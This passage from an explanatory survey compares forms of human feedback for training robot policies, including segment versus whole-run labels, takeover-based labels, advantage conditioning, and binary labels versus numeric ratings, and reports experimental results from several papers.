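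They also used 100 or 500 real human preferences per dataset for two simulated walking and hopping robots. The table shows average scores, and higher is better. The Preference Transformer is another method that first learns a reward model.

| Method | Walker, 100 preferences | Walker, 500 preferences | Hopper, 100 preferences | Hopper, 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rival | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
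| Preference Transformer | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| CPL | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |

CPL's poor result in the second column may come from how the preferences were chosen. One person supplied them by following rules planned in advance, and Hejna and colleagues suspect that these rules did not match the regret model. Because the person gave so few answers, the researchers first trained a network to predict that person's choices between whole segments, then used it to label many more pairs for CPL.

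Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to fine-tune language models, is a special case of CPL in which each segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state. Two recorded robot movements rarely start in the same state, but a planning model can consider several next steps from one state. *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (2025) trains vision-language models to plan tasks in this way, using preferences about which action to choose and what state will result. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL.

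Either loss requires calculating the probability that the robot policy assigns to an action. A VLA that produces actions as a series of tokens, as a language model produces words, gives this probability directly. A diffusion policy produces a movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Calculating the movement's exact probability takes a lot of computation, so the loss has to use an approximation. The CPL experiments tested neither kind of policy and did not use a physical robot.

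### When both segments are bad

A comparison always produces a winner unless the teacher can refuse to choose. Christiano and colleagues let people answer "tie" or "can't tell", but neither answer means both clips were bad. Their system discards a "can't tell" and learns the same thing from a tie between two failures as from a tie between two successes.

Suppose the teacher in the cup example wants L but sees only H and T, and chooses H. A linear reward model starts with weights of zero. Its update subtracts T's features from H's, which, with a step size of 1, raises the weight on "level" to 0.5 and lowers the weight on "low" to −0.5. L then scores 0, H scores 0.5 and T scores −0.5, so the robot will carry the cup high, although the teacher never expressed a wish for that.

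CPL has a similar problem. Without λ, its loss depends only on the probabilities of H and T, so the comparison does not train the robot to choose L. With λ, the loss is lowest when the probability of H is close to 1, which leaves almost no probability for L. Right-or-wrong labels would have marked both H and T as wrong, leaving L as the only candidate.

A comparison that includes L would correct both methods, but somebody has to produce a low, level carry first. If every carry in the data spills coffee, the robot can learn to spill less, but it cannot learn from those comparisons that leaving the cup on the table would be better. To teach it that, the teacher needs to compare a spill with a clip in which the robot does not pick up the cup.

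## How much behaviour one judgement should cover

Suppose the robot in the earlier cup example takes 100 steps to carry the cup across the table, with the bad grip at step 5 and the spill at step 60. A teacher who labels every action can mark step 5 as wrong, but has to give 100 labels, and the grip may look harmless at the time. A teacher who labels the whole run only has to see the spill and give one label, but that "bad" label applies equally to the grip and the other 99 steps.

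Judging segments is a compromise, but the teacher may approve an action that causes a failure in a later segment. If the teacher judges five segments of 20 steps each, they will probably label the third "bad" because of the spill and the first "good", even though the first contains the grip that caused the spill.

### What the theory predicts

The equal segments described earlier come from the mathematical model in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. Each run has H steps and m segments. The reward for each step lies between −r_max and r_max, and the teacher's answer depends on the segment's total reward R:

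P("good") = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed score of zero in place of the second segment's score. The learner fits a reward function to all the labels so far. To explore, it adds random noise to the estimate where the estimate is least certain, then tries the best policy for the noisy reward function.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the model to large sets of states by assuming that the reward is linear in d features. They prove that for any algorithm there is a task on which the total regret after K runs, once K is large enough, is at least a constant times

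d × e^(H r_max / 2m) × √(mK).

Their own algorithm's regret bound contains the same exponential factor. Long segments are therefore extremely costly in this model.

This happens because the probability of "good" levels off near 100 percent as the total rises. Suppose one way of carrying the cup earns 0.5 per step and a slightly worse one earns 0.45. Over 100 steps the totals are 50 and 45, and the teacher says "good" to both practically every time. Over four steps the totals are 2 and 1.8, and the teacher says "good" to the first 88 percent of the time and to the second 86 percent. With enough labels, the learner can detect this small difference.

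These results measure regret for a given number of runs, but a run with m segments takes m labels. With N labels in total, the robot completes N/m runs, and the lower bound on average regret per run becomes proportional to m × e^(H r_max / 2m). The table applies both formulas to a run of 100 steps with r_max = 0.5. In each column, 1 is the lowest possible value.

| Segments per run | Steps per segment | Regret for equal runs | Regret for equal labels |
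|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 billion | 1 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 28 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

With figures in the billions, whole-run labels would teach this learner almost nothing in any practical number of runs. For the same number of labels, four-step segments work best, and labelling every step is about as inefficient as labelling ten-step segments. The formula describes a worst case, so the exact lengths matter less than the general pattern that very short segments waste some labels and very long ones waste nearly all of them.

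If the teacher instead reports the segment's total reward as a number, with some noise, the best achievable regret is about d√(HK), apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of segments. To choose a policy, the learner only needs to predict the total reward for a whole run. Splitting a run into five segments gives the learner five scores instead of one, but each covers only a fifth of the run, and the two effects cancel. So in this model, long segments do harm because the teacher can only answer "good" or "bad". Not knowing which action mattered does little harm by itself, because the learner can work that out by comparing many runs.

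Small simulations in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* are consistent with both results. Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose from 1 to 100 with binary labels on a task with nine states and five actions, but barely changed with summed rewards on a task with three states. The binary test lasted 30,000 runs, so labelling every step took three million labels, which a program supplied.

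Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose where to cut each run after seeing it. Under their analysis, equal segments still do best, because each segment's term in their upper bound grows exponentially with its length. For eight steps with r_max = 0.5, these terms add up to 19 for two segments of four steps, but to 39 for segments of seven steps and one. Since this is only an upper bound, it does not rule out a better cut. The model also assumes that a teacher can judge any segment equally well, but a person may find a complete grasp easier to judge than 20 steps that end halfway through one.

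The most important assumption is that the teacher compares every total with zero. Suppose the teacher instead says "good" when a run is better than the robot's usual standard, a total of 47.5. The teacher would then call the run worth 50 "good" 92 percent of the time and the run worth 45 "good" 8 percent of the time, and one label on a whole run would be far more informative than one on four steps. The case against long segments therefore depends on how people set their standards, and TAMER and COACH make different assumptions about that.

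### From one label per run to a verdict on each action

Amin and colleagues use labels that cover far more behaviour than this theory recommends. Their tasks take 5 to 15 minutes and their robot arms receive 50 commands a second, so one success-or-failure label covers roughly 15,000 to 45,000 commands. Step by step, their method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels the run a success or a failure.
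2. Every step gets a reward of −1, except the last, which gets 0 after a success and a large penalty after a failure. In a successful run, the total reward from any moment onwards is therefore minus the number of steps still to come.
3. A network called the value function learns to predict that total from the camera images and the instruction.
4. The advantage of a short sequence of actions is the reward collected during it, plus the predicted value afterwards, minus the predicted value before.
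5. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the sequence gets the text "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it gets "Advantage: negative".
6. The VLA learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, with this text as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the text is always "Advantage: positive".

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 40 more steps to finish, and ten steps later it predicts 25. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = +5, so the robot is five steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot fumbled and the new prediction were 38, the advantage would be −10 − 38 + 40 = −8. Both sequences could come from the same successful run, but with a threshold of zero, only the first would get a positive mark.

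The value function solves the credit assignment problem by comparing runs. If runs in which the robot uses a certain grip usually fail, the function's prediction drops when the robot takes that grip, long before the coffee spills. It can learn this only if the grip is visible to the cameras and occurs in enough runs with varied outcomes.

The VLA also learns from actions marked negative, which contain information about how the robot moves and what to avoid. A method that copied only the good actions would discard that information. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two standard ways of using advantages, training all three on the same data from a laundry task. The first standard method gives better actions more weight during imitation, and the second adjusts the action probabilities in small steps. Neither improved much on the policy trained from demonstrations, and both fell far short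 of RECAP, so the choice of algorithm can matter a great deal even when the labels are identical.

The researchers measured both the success rate and throughput, the number of successful jobs per hour. The doubled throughput and halved failure rate mentioned earlier were for making espresso and folding varied laundry. The final success rate was above 90 percent on every task except varied laundry. For box assembly, throughput fell after the first round of training and then doubled in the second. Each of these rounds used 600 runs without help and 360 in which a person could step in.

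Two other experiments test whole-run labels more cleanly because nobody corrected the robot. In the first, the robot folded T-shirts, and two rounds of 300 runs each raised throughput by 50 percent. In the second, a stricter version, it had to fold a shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 runs each, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Removing this one kind of mistake took about 1,200 labels, although the robot had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

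RECAP avoids the flat part of the theory's curve. The person judges success against a list of requirements for the task, such as the quality of the fold, instead of comparing a total reward with zero, and the starting policy succeeds often enough for the labels to vary. RECAP also measures how long each run takes. When nearly every run succeeds, the labels no longer distinguish good runs from better ones, but the times still do. In the T-shirt experiment, the first round raised the success rate above 90 percent, and the second mainly made the robot faster.

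### Separating success from speed

RECAP combines success and time in a single value. HABC, the method in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), estimates them separately. One network output predicts the probability that the run will succeed and learns from both successes and failures. Another predicts the number of steps left and learns only from successes, because a failed run never completes the task.

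Each output gives an advantage for a single transition from one state to the next. The viability advantage, A_v, is the change in the log-odds of success. The efficiency advantage, A_e, is the fall in the predicted number of remaining steps, minus the one step used. HABC combines them into a weight:

g = 1 + tanh((1 − p) A_v + p A_e).

Tanh ranges between −1 and 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 2. When success is doubtful, the weight depends mostly on whether the action made success more likely, but when success is almost certain, it depends mostly on speed.

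Suppose the robot rescues a slipping cup and the probability of success, p, rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If A_e is zero, the weight is 1.80. Later, with p at 0.9, the robot adjusts its grip for no reason and the predicted number of remaining steps doesn't change. A_v is then zero, A_e is −1, and the weight is 0.28. The VLA will imitate the rescue much more strongly than the needless adjustment, even if both occurred in the same successful run. Actions from failed runs get a weight of zero, so the VLA doesn't imitate them, but those runs still improve the estimate of p.

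Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot with three tasks: putting a marker in a pencil pouch and zipping it, opening a paper bag and inserting a bottle, and filling a snack bag and pulling its drawstring. The table shows success rates over 50 trials.

| Training | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| HABC, first phase | 60% | 78% | 22% |
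| HABC, best result after further rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |

The first phase gives the fairer comparison of methods, because every method that learned from new runs had the same training budget. HABC had the highest success rate on all three tasks, but on the snack bag the rise from 12 to 22 percent was only from 6 successes to 11, which could be chance. The last row shows what the system eventually achieved after more training and selection of the best version of the policy, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the way the system assigns credit.

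Adding the efficiency output shortened successful runs by 55, 162 and 32 frames on the three tasks. This is good evidence that one success label, combined with the time taken, can teach a robot to work faster. The experiments don't show that HABC is better than RECAP, because the comparison method used only RECAP's idea of filtering actions by advantage, left out its text input, and discarded about three quarters of the robot's own actions.

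### What a takeover shows about the actions around it

Many robots learn from runs in which a person takes control for a while. Suppose a robot tips a cup, a person takes over and levels it, and the robot then finishes the job. Calling the whole successful run "good" would reward the robot for tipping the cup. If the robot instead dropped the cup after the correction, a "bad" label on the whole run would penalise what the person did to help.

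In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) label actions by when a person takes over from the robot. They mark the ten steps before the takeover as undesirable and all other actions, including the person's, as desirable, so nobody has to press a separate button for "bad".

| Part of the run | Amin and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
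|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, before the takeover | Mark depends on estimated advantage | Last ten steps undesirable, earlier ones desirable | No outcome label |
| Person in control | Always positive | Desirable | Actions to imitate, no outcome label |
| Robot, after the last takeover | Mark depends on estimated advantage | Desirable | Success or failure label |

Fang and colleagues' rule is the most cautious, since only the last part of the run shows what the current policy can do without help. But it discards information, because a takeover is strong evidence that something had just gone wrong. Xia and colleagues use that evidence, at the risk of marking the wrong steps. At the 20 actions a second they used on a real robot, their ten-step window lasts half a second, which is within the reaction time that Knox and Stone allowed for a button press. If the person noticed the tilt half a second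 late, the mistake itself could fall outside the window and count as desirable, and a bad grip several seconds earlier certainly would.

With these labels, Xia and colleagues train the policy without a reward model. For an action a in situation o, they compute

r = log [π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o)],

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is a copy from before the training began. If the policy has become twice as likely to take the action, r is 0.69. Training raises r for desirable actions and lowers it for undesirable ones, measured against the average change in the policy. CPL, described earlier, needs a preferred and a rejected segment. This method can learn from one labelled action at a time, without an alternative to compare it with.

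The method also gives more weight to a desirable action if the policy's own choice is still far from it, and to an undesirable action if the policy's choice is still close to it. Training therefore concentrates on mistakes the robot would still make.

On four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 40.5 to 48.0 percent. The same labels without the adjusted weights gave 43.5 percent, and a method that applied preferences to whole trajectories gave 41.5. After training on 20 runs with takeovers, a real robot's success rate at fitting a square piece onto a stick rose from 65 to 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for the trajectory method. With 20 trials each, these rates are 13, 17 and 15 successes, so the differences could be due to chance. The new method also had the highest success rate when the researchers moved the stick, changed its colour or changed the tablecloth, which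 makes a real benefit more likely. But it differs from the trajectory method in its training objective as well as in the length of behaviour it judges, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Labels from takeovers also take more effort than they seem to. The person doesn't have to answer any questions, but does have to watch every run closely enough to step in. Someone who labels finished runs can do something else while the robot works.

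### Two kinds of segment label

*OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each recorded run into segments wherever the gripper opens or closes, because those moments usually separate stages such as reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. Rules assign a goal to each segment. If the run succeeded, every segment counts as having achieved its goal. If it failed, a vision-language model uses the first, middle and last frames of each segment to judge whether the last frame satisfies the goal.

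A failed run can then still provide positive examples. Suppose the robot reaches for the cup, grasps it and carries it to the right place, but drops it there. A whole-run label would mark all of this as a failure, while OGPO can give credit for the first three stages. A segment that achieved its goal gets a progress reward, spread evenly over its steps, and a bonus at the end. A segment that missed its goal gets no progress reward and ends with a penalty. Every step also carries a small penalty to discourage wasted movement. A value function learns from these rewards, and the policy imitates actions with a high advantage more strongly than the rest.

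On LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, OGPO raised the average success rate of a VLA from 77.1 to 97.1 percent. The largest gain was on long tasks, from 43.9 to 93.2 percent. However, the starting policy had seen only a few demonstrations, and plain imitation of the full set reached 96.85 percent. OGPO had a clearer advantage when a command to open or close the gripper was reversed for 20 steps during a run. It then succeeded 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for imitation of the full set. On MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, OGPO raised the success rates of two VLAs from 50.8 to 81.0 percent and from 43.8 to 67.2 percent.

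Gao and colleagues found that removing the rewards for achieved goals did more harm than removing any other part of the reward. They did not compare segment labels with whole-run labels under the same algorithm, so the size of the gain from dividing the runs remains unknown. Their rule for making segments also suits some tasks better than others, since wiping a table may not involve opening or closing the gripper at all. Even a correct answer from the model can hide a mistake. After the bad grip in the cup example, the last frame shows the cup in the gripper, so the grasp counts as achieved. (Wrong answers from automatic judges are a separate problem.)

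An experiment published the same month favoured whole-run labels. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot that could work faster or more smoothly on request. A program measured a quality such as speed over each successful run and sorted the runs into four equal groups. Every action got its run's group number, and the policy was trained with that number as an extra input. The researchers then ran the policy with the best group's number, added the new successful runs to the data, sorted all the runs again and retrained the policy.

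One test compared this with labels for short segments. The program measured the speed of the robot's hand from eight steps before each action to eight steps after it. Because some stages of a task are faster than others, it divided each run into ten stages and sorted the speeds separately within each stage. A third version used both labels. The table shows the results after nine rounds of collecting runs and retraining, with 300 runs per round. Square is a simulated task for one arm, and Transport is a harder one for two.

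| Label | Success on Square | Speed on Square (mm per step) | Success on Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 84.3% | 6.08 | 13.3% |
| Short segment | 48.0% | 4.80 | 3.7% |
| Both | 71.0% | 5.07 | 4.0% |

The segment labels made the robot less successful and, on Square, slower, even though they measured speed. Kang and colleagues think this is because the labels still depended on the stage of the task as much as on how well the robot was performing. A robot can also raise its local score by moving fast without getting closer to finishing. When carrying a cup, for example, it could score well by waving the cup about quickly. The score for a whole successful run does not reward this in the same way, because every run in the training data completed the task.

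Each version went through the whole training process only once. The 36-point gap on Square is large, but in the paper's experiment on a different task, success rates across repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 21 points. The test also covered only speed, not the smoothness or steadiness that the researchers studied elsewhere.

More importantly, the labels for these runs are bands that a program computed from measured speed, not human judgements, and even the slowest band contains only successes. A person judging a segment would probably allow for the robot having to slow down to insert a part, but the program could make that allowance only roughly. The result is therefore strong evidence against rewarding speed in short windows, but little evidence about human verdicts on segments. It doesn't contradict the OGPO results either, because OGPO's labels record whether a segment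 reached a goal, which the speed labels did not.

### A comparison at equal effort

A fair test would have three groups of people label runs from the same robot, with one group judging whole runs, another judging segments, and a third judging single actions. The groups would need equal working time rather than equal numbers of labels, because some labels take much longer than others. A person might judge a folded shirt from a photograph in 10 seconds, but need two and a half minutes to watch a ten-minute run at four times normal speed and judge five segments. In an hour, that person could judge 360 whole runs, or 120 segments from 24 runs.

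The 360 runs would take 60 hours of robot time, and the 24 runs would take four hours. The experiment should therefore compare the methods twice. The first comparison would give both methods equal teacher time and as many runs as each can use, and the second would also give them equal robot time. Whole-run labels might do better in the first comparison and segment labels in the second. The better choice would then depend on whether people or robots were in shorter supply.

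All the labels should go to the same algorithm, which could treat each one as a reward at the end of the behaviour it covers and compute advantages from those rewards. Either all groups or none should have access to the length of each run, since it adds information that the teacher did not provide. Takeovers should be absent or the same across groups. The segments should be cut in two ways, into equal lengths and at natural events such as a grasp, because the theory favours equal lengths but people may find segments cut at natural events easier to judge.

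The tasks should include one in which an early mistake shows up late, like the bad grip, and one in which mistakes are visible at once. Segment labels will probably have their greatest advantage in the second. The test should also start from policies at several levels of skill, because the information in a whole-run label depends on how often the policy succeeds. A correct label provides one bit if half of all runs succeed, but only 0.47 bits if 90 percent do.

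The comparison would also need more trials than most robot experiments include. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent, the researchers would need about 350 trials of each policy. They should train each policy several times, since two policies trained on the same labels can perform quite differently.

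## Whether two values are enough, and how feedback types are classified

A teacher who can answer only "good" or "bad" gives the same rating when a robot carrying a cup spills one drop and when it spills everything. A scale from 0 to 10 would let the teacher separate the two, but the teacher would then have to decide between a 3 and a 4. Experiments on whether to use two values or a scale are hard to compare because kinds of feedback also differ in other ways, such as whether the teacher judges one run or compares two. Several classifications help to distinguish these differences.

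### Sorting methods by what the teacher provides

Schmittle and colleagues sort nine earlier works by the type of feedback and by whether the method models noise in it. Seven appear above. The eighth is DAgger, by Ross and colleagues, in which an expert gives the correct action at every step and the robot retrains on all the answers so far. In the ninth, by Bajcsy and colleagues, a person pushes a robot's arm as it moves, and the robot adjusts its reward weights after each push. The last column compares each entry with the method itself.

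| Work | Feedback type | Models noise | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Actions | No | Fits |
| Shivaswamy and Joachims | Actions | Yes | The action only has to be better, not correct |
| Bajcsy and colleagues | Trajectory perturbations | No | Doubtful |
| Losey and O'Malley | Trajectory perturbations | Yes | Fits |
| Christiano and colleagues | Binary preferences | Yes | People could also answer "tie" or "can't tell" |
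| MacGlashan and colleagues | Reward | No | COACH treats the signal as an advantage |
| Arumugam and colleagues | Reward | No | Deep COACH does the same |
| Crammer and Gentile | Correct or incorrect | Yes | The correct label varies at random, but the teacher reports it truthfully |
| Cui and Niekum | Good or bad parts of trajectories | Yes | Fits |

The entry for Bajcsy and colleagues is doubtful because Schmittle and colleagues themselves call the method Bayesian. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also describe the method as estimating the most probable reward function given the correction. That estimate needs a formula for how people's corrections vary, which is a noise model.

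"Reward" describes the number a person enters, not how COACH interprets it. It also covers interfaces as different as the slider for the virtual dog and the three-value controller for the TurtleBot, so the classification can't help determine how many values a teacher needs.

### Every answer as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat all feedback as a choice from a set of options. The designer specifies the set, C, and a grounding, ψ, which translates each option into a robot trajectory. If r is the total reward of a trajectory, the probability that a person chooses option c is

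P(c | r) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / (sum of e^(β r(ψ(b))) over all options b in C).

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option, like α in Cui and Niekum's formula.

When the options are two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The framework also covers an off switch. Pressing it corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is for the rest of the run, and leaving it alone corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to follow. If a person presses it, the robot can infer that stopping was probably better than continuing.

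"Good" and "bad" are less obvious because neither word describes a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues ground "good" in the trajectory the robot performed, ξ, and "bad" in the one the person had expected, ξ_exp:

P("good" | r) = e^(β r(ξ)) / (e^(β r(ξ)) + e^(β r(ξ_exp))).

A good-or-bad label on one run thus amounts to a comparison with the run the teacher expected, which nobody has shown. In the cup example, the low, level carry (L) scores 3, the high carry (H) scores 2 and the tilted carry (T) scores 1. Suppose β is 1 and the robot carries the cup high. A teacher who expected a tilted cup calls this "good" 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a teacher who expected a high carry and 27 percent for one who expected a low, level carry.

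The designer still has to define "good" in this framework by choosing the options and the grounding. If the expected run always scores zero and β is 1, the formula is the one from the theory of segment feedback. If the expected score is the current policy's average, the result is a noisy version of COACH's assumption. Cui and Niekum's formula corresponds to a different set of options, as if the teacher had picked the robot's action from all the available ones. With the same scores and reliability, their teacher calls H "good" 24 percent of the time, whatever the teacher expected. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about options nobody observes can lead to a wrong reward function.

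The main practical benefit is that a robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. It can also calculate which kind to ask for next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons were most informative later, which is consistent with the proof described earlier.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if the reward is linear and the teacher can compare any two trajectories, the full set of comparisons leaves less doubt about the reward than all possible demonstrations or corrections. This is because demonstrations and corrections only relate trajectories with the same starting state. The proof assumes unlimited answers, so it doesn't show how much a person could teach in an hour with each type of feedback.

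### Nine dimensions of feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and describes feedback along nine dimensions. The table shows where the main kinds of binary judgement fall on these dimensions.

| Dimension | What it records | Action label | Segment label | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the person evaluates, instructs, describes or has no intention | Evaluates | Evaluates | Evaluates |
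| Expression | Explicit, or implicit like a facial expression | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Whether the person volunteers the feedback or the system asks | Often volunteers | Either | System usually asks |
| Target relation | Absolute or relative to another behaviour | Absolute | Absolute | Relative |
| Content level | A particular behaviour, a feature of it, or the context | Behaviour | Behaviour | Behaviour |
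| Target actuality | Observed or hypothetical behaviour | Observed | Observed | Observed |
| Temporal granularity | Step, segment, episode or behaviour in general | Step | Segment | Segment or episode |
| Choice set size | Two values, several or infinitely many | Two | Two | Two |
| Exclusivity | The only source of learning or one of several | Either | Either | Either |

The number of values feedback can take is thus separate from whether the teacher compares trajectories. A teacher can rate a single carry from 0 to 10, or say how much better one carry was than another. Bıyık describes an interface for saying how much better one option is and reports that it significantly increased the information in each preference.

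Metz and colleagues classify feedback by how people give it, not by how an algorithm interprets it, so TAMER and COACH are classified the same way. They count feedback as relative only if the person sees two behaviours side by side, so "good" is absolute in their classification, although it is relative in Jeon and colleagues' formula.

They also list seven qualities of good feedback. The argument for two values relies mostly on ease, meaning low effort, and precision, which includes consistency. The argument for a longer scale relies on expressiveness and informativeness.

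### Ninety people watching a robot press a button

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a good-or-bad label as a rating with two values. Each label carries at most 1 bit of information. A rating from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits, but much of this is lost if the person would give the same behavior a different number next time. A 0-to-10 scale also has no natural boundary between good and bad, and the step from 3 to 5 may not mean the same to a person as the step from 5 to 7.

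Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, tested two kinds of feedback with 90 online workers. Everyone watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm moving towards a green button, each showing one action. Half answered "good" or "bad", and half gave a number from 0 to 10. Participants were not told that the last 100 clips repeated the first 100. Three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand did not notice the repetition.

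The table shows how often people gave the same answer when a clip was repeated. The last column shows the agreement expected from someone who answers at random, with each answer equally likely.

| Scale | What counts as agreement | Participants | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50.0% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 25.6% |
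| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40.5% |

With a tolerance of 2 points, the ratings were about as consistent as the binary labels. Even with this tolerance, random ratings would agree less often than random binary labels. However, people who use only part of the scale agree with themselves more often by chance. A 4 and a 6 also count as agreement, although one could mean "bad" and the other "good".

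The ratings were less stable in other respects. Between the two halves, 27 of the 45 people who gave ratings changed their pattern of answers significantly, compared with 15 of the 45 who gave binary labels. In the rating group, a typical participant's answers also differed significantly from those of 84 percent of the others, compared with 58 percent in the binary group. Part of this may be because a finer scale makes the same difference in attitude easier to detect.

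Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely binary labels and ratings followed the quantities that TAMER, COACH and policy shaping are designed to estimate. Measured by time, ratings also took about as much effort as binary labels. The whole session averaged 29 minutes 22 seconds with binary labels and 29 minutes 56 seconds with ratings.

### Finding each teacher's line between good and bad

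To make the ratings usable, Yu and colleagues developed STEADY, which sorts each person's ratings into a positive and a negative pile:

1. Split the first 20 ratings at their average.
2. Try each new rating in both piles, and leave it in the one that makes the piles further apart.
3. Label the rating positive or negative according to its pile.
4. Give it more weight if it lies beyond its pile's average, away from the other pile, and less if it lies between the two averages.

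If a new rating could belong to either pile, the algorithm also moves outliers between the piles to reduce the overlap. It measures the gap between the piles with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the ratings in one pile would have to move to match the other. When the piles do not overlap, the distance is the difference between their averages.

Suppose a lenient teacher's positive pile contains 7, 8 and 9, and the negative pile contains 2, 3 and 4. Adding a new 4 to the positive pile would reduce the gap between the piles' averages from 5 to 4, while adding it to the negative pile would reduce the gap only to 4.75, so the 4 counts as bad. If a strict teacher's positive pile contains 4, 5 and 6, and the negative pile contains 0, 1 and 2, the same calculation makes a 4 good.

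Yu and colleagues then trained a TAMER agent on each participant's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. Scores could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY scored 4.22 points more on average than those trained on binary labels. They also scored 5.12 points more than agents trained on the raw ratings minus 5, and 4.99 more than agents trained by treating every rating above 5 as "good". Agents trained with a rule that compared each rating with the person's recent average did worst, scoring 6.07 points less than those trained with STEADY.

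The raw ratings therefore did about 0.9 points worse than binary labels, and the longer scale helped only after processing. The experiment doesn't show which part of the processing mattered, because no agent learned from STEADY's positive and negative labels without the weights. Everyone judged the same recording of a partly trained robot, so nobody could adjust their standard in response to a robot learning from their feedback.

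*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) provides further evidence that people's ratings are usable despite their inconsistency. Its eight participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar total rewards, which a simulated teacher would not do, but agents trained on the human ratings performed only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones.

Long behaviours can take much longer to score with numbers than to mark with labels. In *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 12 people annotated 100 recorded robot runs. Scoring progress with numbers took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76 percent of the annotations without changes. Marking stretches as "suboptimal" or "regressed" and leaving the rest as normal took 1.4 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 90 percent. Acceptance means only that the annotator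 followed the instructions, and the comparison doesn't measure what a robot learns from each kind of annotation.

Cao and colleagues use three levels to distinguish suboptimal behavior from lost progress. A misaligned screw that the robot still holds is suboptimal, while a dropped screw is regressed because the robot has lost some of its progress. People also mark where each subtask ends, which raises the labeling time to 1.5 minutes. A program then calculates a fine-grained progress score from these labels, so people don't have to choose numbers. The score rises quickly during normal stretches, more slowly during suboptimal ones, and drops to its value at the start of the current subtask after a regression.

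### Turning live ratings into comparisons

STEADY finds each person's dividing line, but the line can move during training. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) doesn't need a line because it compares ratings that a person gave within a few seconds of each other. It used recorded feedback from 50 people who moved a slider between −1 and 1 while watching agents learn three simulated visual tasks: bowling, searching for treasure, and hide and seek. People often gave very similar behaviour different ratings at different times.

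Their method takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair. The behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, but the pair is a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the slider's range. A reward model then learns from these comparisons as if the person had made them directly.

For example, ratings of 0.60, 0.57 and 0.20 produce one tie and two preferences. If the person later becomes stricter and rates the same behaviours 0.10, 0.07 and −0.30, the comparisons don't change. Ten ratings produce 45 pairs, but these come from only ten human judgements, so they provide less information than 45 separate comparisons.

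Ji and Chen tested how agents performed when people stopped giving feedback and the agents kept learning from the reward model. The baseline was a model that predicted the ratings directly. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the comparisons produced better agents than the baseline on all three tasks. With feedback from all 50 people, the comparisons produced slightly worse agents than the baseline on the treasure task. Removing either the five-second limit or the ties reduced performance.

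Another version combined the 50 people's reward models. Each model voted on which of two behaviours was better, and the votes became a label between 0 and 1. This version gave the best results overall, and on the two tasks with an expert-written reward function, its agents also beat those trained on that function. Reducing the label to two values by majority vote made the agents worse, because a narrow majority then counted as much as a unanimous one.

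These results suggest that the order of two ratings a few seconds apart is more reliable than the ratings themselves. They don't show whether a scale is better than two buttons, because nobody in the study gave binary labels. The tests also didn't use a physical robot.

### Several questions with two answers each

A longer scale does not help a teacher who likes one thing about a movement and dislikes another. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one run it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses a spatula but drops the toast. A single preference between the runs forces the teacher to weigh hygiene against success, and the robot never learns how the teacher weighed them.

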